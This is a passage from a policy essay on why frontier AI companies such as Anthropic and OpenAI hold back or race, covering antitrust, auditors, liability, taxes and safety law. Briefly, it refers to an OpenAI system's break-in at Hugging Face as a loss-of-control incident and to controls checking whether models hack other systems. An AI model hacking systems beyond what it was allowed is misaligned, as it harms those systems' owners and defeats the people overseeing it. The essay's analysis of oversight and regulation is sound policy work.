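The two lists are hard to weigh against each other because they are evidence about different things. Amodei's shows that Anthropic will sometimes give up revenue for safety, and Calvin's shows that the company is still in the race. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic's business plan depends on recursive self-improvement and that the company will lose to its rivals without it. If that reading is right, Anthropic is counting on the same process to stay in business that Amodei wants to limit by law.

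Anthropic's lobbying has been mixed too. It supported SB 53, a California law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans. But it also shared with Congress a draft federal bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Calvin argued that the bill would make it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model. In November, Amodei wrote that federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further.

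In 2024, OpenAI opposed a California bill that would have required AI developers to guard against catastrophic harm and keep a way to shut their models down. It argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Elon Musk supported the bill, but the governor vetoed it.

Money from the AI industry has gone to both sides of the political debate over AI rules. In August 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI rules and began with more than $100 million. Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's. Meta set up its own political groups that year. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

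These contributions are better evidence of what the donors want from the law than their speeches are. Anthropic's donation is what we would expect from a trapped company. Brockman's is harder to reconcile with the November 2026 statement in which he and Altman called for common limits. He may have changed his mind after the Hugging Face attack, or he may support limits that companies design but oppose those that legislators write.

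Independent graders have found large gaps between companies' promises and the evidence that they kept them. In 2025, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani scored 16 companies on the voluntary commitments they had made to the White House. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over 50%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%. The scores are based on what companies disclose, so a company that protected its weights well but said nothing about it would score badly.

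The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ each in its December 2025 *AI Safety Index*. No company got better than a D for its plans to prevent catastrophic loss of control. These grades predate the pauses and delays of 2026.

### Alarm held back by competition

The simplest explanation is that many people in these companies are frightened but would lose too much by stopping alone. This explanation fits the conditional promises, the waiting period that Anthropic keeps short on its own, and the large number of employees who signed the July letter. Many of those employees presumably own shares or options in their companies, so a slowdown could cost them money.

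Amodei says that competition also pulls companies toward safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice persuaded them to choose Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

This "Race to the Top" rewards a company for being careful. It probably works for measures that cost little compared with the value of a good researcher, such as publishing a risk report. But if careful companies attracted enough talent and customers to make up for going slower, Amodei wouldn't need Congress to limit how fast companies move. He accepts that commercial competition also drives companies to cut corners, and that being ahead helps Anthropic influence others but also speeds up the whole field.

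Fear of competition also does not explain why the companies leave some risks in place that they could easily reduce. For example, giving evaluators fuller access would delay few products. The companies' reluctance to give it looks more like an ordinary wish to protect trade secrets.

### Rules that would burden newcomers

Critics suspect that the leading companies want regulation because smaller rivals couldn't afford to comply. According to Freedom Bunker's summary, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, argues that rules made for companies with large legal teams let incumbents "close the club" behind them. The critics are right that the same compliance cost would burden a smaller company more. If audits and risk reports cost $50 million a year, they would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company with sales of $50 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up with sales of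 $100 million.

However, Amodei's proposed waiting period for models that advance the frontier would mainly slow the companies already at the frontier. A start-up behind them could keep working and narrow the gap. The rule would hold it back only when it came close to overtaking the leaders, though that is when they would most like to stop it.

David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Anthropic's later delay partly meets that challenge. But a company that didn't slow down could still be sincere about the risks, because competition could keep it from slowing down alone.

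Self-interest helps explain which rules the companies prefer. Anthropic's draft bill would have replaced some state rules with federal ones that suited it better. OpenAI proposed a measure it already uses. A company can want a rule because it fears a disaster and still try to write the rule in its own favor.

### Caution before a stock-market listing

The timing of Amodei's essays has made some people suspicious. He published the first six weeks before Anthropic filed its prospectus and the second 11 days after its shares began trading. The company raised a record $81.3 billion. A reputation for responsibility could attract investors, and a warning that AI may soon transform the world also suggests that the company building it will be valuable.

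Anthropic's prospectus is weak evidence that the company is alarmed. Companies must tell investors about serious risks, and a company is harder to sue over a risk it has disclosed. Anthropic devoted 93 pages to risks, compared with 38 in SpaceX's filing, but lawyers have reason to list every risk they can think of.

Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the delay, but this is only weak evidence that investors didn't see the delay as a heavy cost. Tech Trenches notes that the index provider MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes that day, which forced index funds to buy. Investors may also have already known about the delay from the prospectus.

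Other evidence makes it less likely that the listing was the main motive. Amodei signed the extinction statement more than three years before the sale. People at Google and Meta, which have been publicly traded for years, signed the July letter. Altman said in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. He may have had other reasons to wait, but a company that wanted to profit from a surge in concern about safety would more likely have brought its listing forward.

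A stock market listing can still affect how a company describes its restraint. The October prospectus called the training delay a possible competitive disadvantage and the November essay presented it as an example for the industry, though both descriptions can be accurate.

Competition is the best of the three explanations for the gap between what Anthropic and OpenAI ask for and what they do on their own. Self-interest better explains their choice of rules, and the listing mostly explains timing and tone. There is much less evidence about Google, Meta and SpaceX.

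It will be clearer in January how long Anthropic is willing to delay for the sake of security. If its security work is unfinished by then and Google is still releasing models, Amodei will have to extend the delay, which will hurt the company more the longer it lasts, or decide that the work is good enough.

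## Rules that would change what each firm gains from restraint

Anthropic would give up less by extending its training delay if a rule imposed the same delay on its rivals. Other rules could let companies see what their competitors are doing, or make rushing more expensive. None of these rules addresses every way companies can end up acting against their own interests.

| Remedy | What it changes for a company | Where it helps most | What it leaves untouched |
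|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among companies | Rivals hold back too | Safety races between a few companies | Companies that stay out |
| Evaluators and auditors | Cheating comes to light sooner | Promises that rivals can't check | Companies that promised nothing |
| Legal minimum | Competitors can't gain by doing less | Safety races | Competition above the minimum |
| Liability and insurance | It pays for more of the harm it causes | Losses that fall on victims | Sales that layoffs cost other firms |
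| Tax on the harmful act | Each further step costs more | Layoffs and overbuilding | Harm that nobody can measure |
| Subsidy or fee for a shared input | Supplying the input pays | Training beginners, new writing | Dangers from the AI itself |

### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight, a law firm, explains that courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal "per se", without asking whether they did any good. Courts judge other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

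A joint slowdown could count as a limit on output because AI companies compete largely by improving their models. If they all agree to improve more slowly, subscribers get less for their money, much as diners would if every restaurant in town agreed to serve smaller portions.

Concern for safety may not protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act doesn't let competitors defend an agreement by claiming that competition itself is dangerous.

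Four AI subscribers made a similar point when they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX on September 18, 2026. They argue in their complaint that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They want triple damages. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the subscribers rely almost entirely on public statements. Amodei had written that some safety talks would need a narrow antitrust waiver, and two days later Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. The subscribers cite both remarks as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk.

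They still have to show that the executives agreed to something and didn't just praise an essay, and Google's four model releases that autumn don't support that claim.

Even the possibility of legal costs can discourage restraint. In the earlier assurance game, two firms each get 2 by holding back together, while a firm that goes ahead alone gets 1. If coordinating exposed each firm to an expected legal bill of 1.5, each would get only 0.5 from holding back together. Each firm would then do better by going ahead, whatever the other did, and the game would become a prisoner's dilemma.

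### The dispute over an exemption

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Most officials who have commented dislike the idea. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", as quoted on the legal site Mondaq. He meant that the companies were seeking protection from competitors. David Sacks suspected the same. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

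Two former antitrust enforcers thought the companies could already do what safety required. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC before Ferguson, said existing laws could deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that companies didn't need to coordinate to make safe products and that the law didn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety.

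Stanley Woodward, who now runs that division, was more welcoming. According to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*, he offered to meet any frontier company with a concern, but said in mid-September that none had asked. He also suggested updating a 2014 policy statement that reassured companies they could share technical information about cyberattacks.

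That statement is a good guide for warnings about software flaws or escaped agents, but it is much less helpful on whether rivals may agree on when to train or release a model. Much of the disagreement comes from this difference, because people who say no exemption is needed are often thinking about shared warnings, while Amodei also wants companies to coordinate their pace.

One argument against an antitrust exemption is that companies have lawful alternatives. Any company can slow down on its own, and competitors can lobby together for a law that binds them all, since courts generally protect joint lobbying from antitrust claims. An exemption might also shelter deals that have little to do with safety. Most of the antitrust experts polled in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One expert pointed to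 a long history of industries using safety to justify anticompetitive standards.

The argument for an antitrust exemption is that agency guidance can't stop customers from suing. Guidance describes what the agencies intend to do and may persuade a judge, but only Congress can change the law. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already limits the damages that registered joint research ventures face, but it would probably give more protection to companies that share a safety laboratory than to companies that promise to do less research.

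An exemption therefore matters most for agreements about pace. It would matter much less if Congress set the pace by law, because companies then wouldn't need an agreement.

As of early December, the agencies don't appear to have issued any guidance on joint AI safety work. The Justice Department published a memo on December 3, but it concerns how prosecutors will judge a company's own controls and creates no new duties (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*). The department and the FTC are revising their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

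### Carmakers who agreed to do no better

In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for an agreement that held back a safety technology. Daimler also took part but escaped a fine by revealing the arrangement.

The three companies had technology that injects a fluid called AdBlue into diesel exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides, which damage people's lungs. Between 2009 and 2014, they agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and how far a car should travel between refills. This assured each company that its rivals wouldn't clean their exhaust more thoroughly than the law required, so none of the three had to compete on cleanliness, while other people breathed the pollution.

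AI companies could do similar harm with an agreement that looked responsible. If they all promised to test new models for exactly 14 days, none could attract customers or recruits by testing for 60. An agreement on a minimum that leaves each company free to do more avoids this problem. The Commission accepted some of the carmakers' cooperation, such as their work on a standard filler neck for the AdBlue tank.

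### Who checks the companies

Evaluators inside a company can make promises of restraint more credible without any deal between competitors. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. In the earlier repeated game, a firm that could hide its cheating for four periods would hold back only if it valued the next period's profit at 84% or more of today's. If evaluators revealed the cheating after one period, 50% would be enough.

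Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit such evaluators, though neither has given them an employee's full access. Six companies have accepted outside auditors, a weaker check, by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. They are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes the accord's four layers:

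- Controls that track whether models behave as intended, including whether they hack other systems.
- An internal team that checks the controls and fixes problems.
- An outside auditor that tests whether the controls work.
- A committee of independent directors that reviews the audits and makes the company act on them.

On December 3, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of 2026, and to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by that date.

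Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, notes that the accord has no enforcement mechanism and that the White House task force overseeing it has no statutory authority. The accord also doesn't require anyone to slow down. If each company sets its own minimum standards, one signatory could comply with much less testing than another.

Auditors also have a reason to be lenient when the company they audit chooses and pays them. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied this problem in Gujarat, India, where auditors often reported that a factory's pollution was just below the legal limit when it was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had some of their work rechecked. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

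California has taken a step in this direction with two newly signed laws. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, and SB 813 sets up a framework for organizations that verify the safety of AI systems (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026).

### A legal minimum for every large developer

A law can remove the disadvantage of slowing down first. When two firms compete for a prize of 100, a careful firm expects only 17 if its rival hurries. If a law makes both firms take care, each expects 47.5, 10 more than if both hurry.

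The law has to make hurrying unprofitable, though. At the lower level of risk, a firm gains 20.5 by hurrying, whatever its rival does, so a penalty that every violator pays has to exceed 20.5. If the regulator catches only half of all violations, the penalty has to exceed 41. If the penalty is large enough, neither firm hurries, so neither has to pay it.

Three laws already apply to large developers or soon will.

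| Law | Main duties | Timing | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test the most powerful models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety plan, report critical incidents | Since January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
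| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California's | From January 2027 | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |

For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the highest European fine would be $1.5 billion. A California fine of $1 million would be 0.002% of its revenue. A fine that small might persuade a company to file a report on time, but not to give up months of sales.

California also lets each developer write its own safety plan, so a cautious company must follow stricter rules than a careless one. On November 18, Governor Gavin Newsom released proposals that would change this. The state would set the baseline, require independent testing from training onward, and gain the power to order a shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors. These measures would affect a company's choices much more than the current fines do, because a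 company can lose a whole product in a shutdown. The European Commission can already have a dangerous model withdrawn from the market.

The United States has no comparable federal law. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, note that informal negotiations ended the summer's federal restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models within weeks. Orders like these apply to one company at a time, so they can put that company behind its rivals, the problem a common minimum is supposed to solve.

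Congress may now be more willing to act. Democrats won both chambers in November, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. But it is unclear what the new majority will propose, and President Trump, who opposes strict rules, can veto its bills.

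### Why companies can't just pay each other to stop

In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase argued that people who harm one another can sometimes solve the problem by bargaining. In the earlier two-firm prisoner's dilemma, A gains 1 and B loses 3 if A goes ahead while B holds back. B could pay A 2 to hold back too, leaving A with 2 instead of 1 and B with a loss of 2 instead of 3. If the firms can bargain at no cost and enforce the deal, they don't need a tax or a regulator.

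Bargaining gets much harder as the number of firms grows. Suppose there are a thousand firms, and an action earns 1 for the firm that takes it but costs the group 3, split evenly. Each of the other firms loses only 0.003, so at least 333 of them would have to contribute before the firm agreed to stop. Each would prefer to let the others pay, and they would have to negotiate a similar deal with every firm.

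There are few enough frontier companies to negotiate directly, but they would face other difficulties. A company might threaten to race just to be paid for stopping. Payments to delay a product can also break antitrust law, as the Supreme Court held in 2013 in a case about a drug company that paid makers of cheaper versions to wait. And the billions of people who would suffer most from a disaster would not be part of the negotiations. Coase himself thought regulation might work better when a harm affects many people, as smoke does.

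### Making companies pay for near misses

Liability laws let victims claim compensation without bargaining first, but a company that can't pay in full may ignore most of the danger. The company in the earlier example had assets of 10 and a 1% chance of causing 5,000 in harm, and it refused a precaution that cost 1. If the law required it to insure the first 500 of harm, a fair premium would be 5 without the precaution and nothing with it. The company would then take the precaution, even though the insurance covers only a tenth of the possible harm.

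Insurance can reward a precaution only if the insurer can check whether the company took it. Otherwise the insurer would charge the same premium either way. Insurers also have little experience of AI disasters, so they may charge too much or refuse to cover them.

No insurer could cover the worst cases. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed a way around this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would impose punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, when an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. The company would in effect pay for the catastrophe in advance, while it still can.

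Suppose a careless practice has a 10% chance of causing an accident that costs 1, and a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs 1,000. The expected harm is 1.1. If the company can pay at most 100, it expects to pay only 0.2, because it would cover only a tenth of the catastrophe's cost. Punitive damages of 9 for each small accident, on top of the 1 in compensation, would raise its expected payment to 1.1, the full expected harm.

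To set that figure, a court would need to know how likely the catastrophe was, which experts dispute. The court would also face a legal limit, since the Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. The right multiple could be well above that, such as 49 if the catastrophe in the example cost 5,000. The method also fails if no smaller accidents come before the catastrophe. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face looks like the kind of warning Weil has in mind, because the same loss of control in a more capable system could have done far more damage.

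American officials have so far looked mainly at existing laws. The White House task force is considering how current liability law applies to AI companies, Baker Botts reports. According to Smalley, the Justice Department wrote in its December memo that unplanned behavior by an AI system doesn't by itself make a company criminally liable.

### Taxes and fixed limits

Liability doesn't address the harm a company does when it lays off workers who buy from its competitors, because courts don't make employers compensate other firms for lost sales. A tax on each automated job, set at 0.30 in the earlier example, could address that harm if the government could define an automated job. That is hard when a company uses software instead of hiring someone, or gives software half of a person's tasks.

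Spending on data centers is easier to measure. Four companies competing for a prize of 100 spend a total of 75. A dollar-for-dollar tax on that spending would cut construction to 37.5, but the companies would pay another 37.5 in tax, and each would still expect a profit of 6.25. If the government returned the revenue in equal shares, each would expect 15.6. As with the automation tax, the owners gain only if they get the revenue back. The tax could also do harm if the companies are building to meet real demand.

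The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that when a regulator is unsure what restraint will cost, a fixed limit works better than a tax if each additional unit of an activity does much more harm than the last, and a tax works better if each does only slightly more. One more layoff probably does about as much harm as the last, which favors a tax. A model that crosses an unknown threshold could do vastly more harm than one just below it. This favors a limit on training or release, because the regulator can't be sure how far companies will go under a tax.

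### Foreign rivals and open models

A law that restrains companies in one country can leave them exposed to rivals elsewhere. American developers worry most about China. Amodei has said democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, so a longer lead would leave more room for caution. Some members of Congress want tighter controls on exports of AI chips, which could lengthen the lead. But a company may use a longer lead to race further ahead.

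Chinese companies have little reason to join a plan intended to keep them behind. Tom's Hardware reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* that *China Daily*, a state newspaper, called the American companies' proposal a club that drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list. In September, the American and Chinese governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue. Neither limits what companies may build, so an American company can't yet count on Chinese rivals to hold back.

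Governments can regulate some foreign companies by setting conditions on access to their markets. The EU's rules apply to any developer that offers its models in Europe, wherever it trained them. The Montreal Protocol used trade in a similar way, by restricting CFC trade with countries that hadn't joined, which gave them an economic reason to join. The EU's rules have less influence over a foreign company that sells only in its home country.

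Anyone can download the weights of an open model. A regulator can order a company to switch off its own servers, but it can't recall copies on thousands of other computers. People who modify those copies may also have too few assets to pay for any harm they cause. The best time to apply a rule is therefore before the developer publishes the weights, when one identifiable company still controls the model.

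Regulators also need something they can measure. California and the EU both decide which models to scrutinize most closely by how much computing power went into training them. Computing power is fairly easy to measure but only a rough guide to danger, since a company can make a model more capable afterward or find a way to train the next one with less of it. A strict limit on computing power would push companies to do both.

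### Incumbents who help write the rules

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit, which economists call regulatory capture. AI companies are unusually well placed to do this because they know much more about their models than officials do.

Hassabis has proposed a self-regulatory organization modeled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers, and Altman and Musk praised the idea. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, who leads the task force, may let industry leaders set one up. Such a body could hire experts and update its rules faster than Congress. But FINRA works under a law that requires most brokers to join, and a government agency approves its rules. If AI companies ran a similar body without that supervision, they could choose tests that only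 they could afford or penalties too small to matter.

Ramzanali and Lenhart would prefer a new federal agency that enforces safety testing and also protects competition. Companies can capture an agency too, especially if its staff hope to work for them later. But giving the agency both duties would make it harder to defend a safety rule that mainly kept newcomers out.

Exempting small companies reduces that danger but creates another. California applies its main duties only to developers with revenue above $500 million, which spares start-ups the cost. Yet start-ups are the least able to pay for an accident, so they have the weakest financial reason to prevent one. An insurance requirement based on a model's capabilities, regardless of its developer's size, would close that gap. It would also make entry more expensive, so incumbents might support it to keep out competitors.
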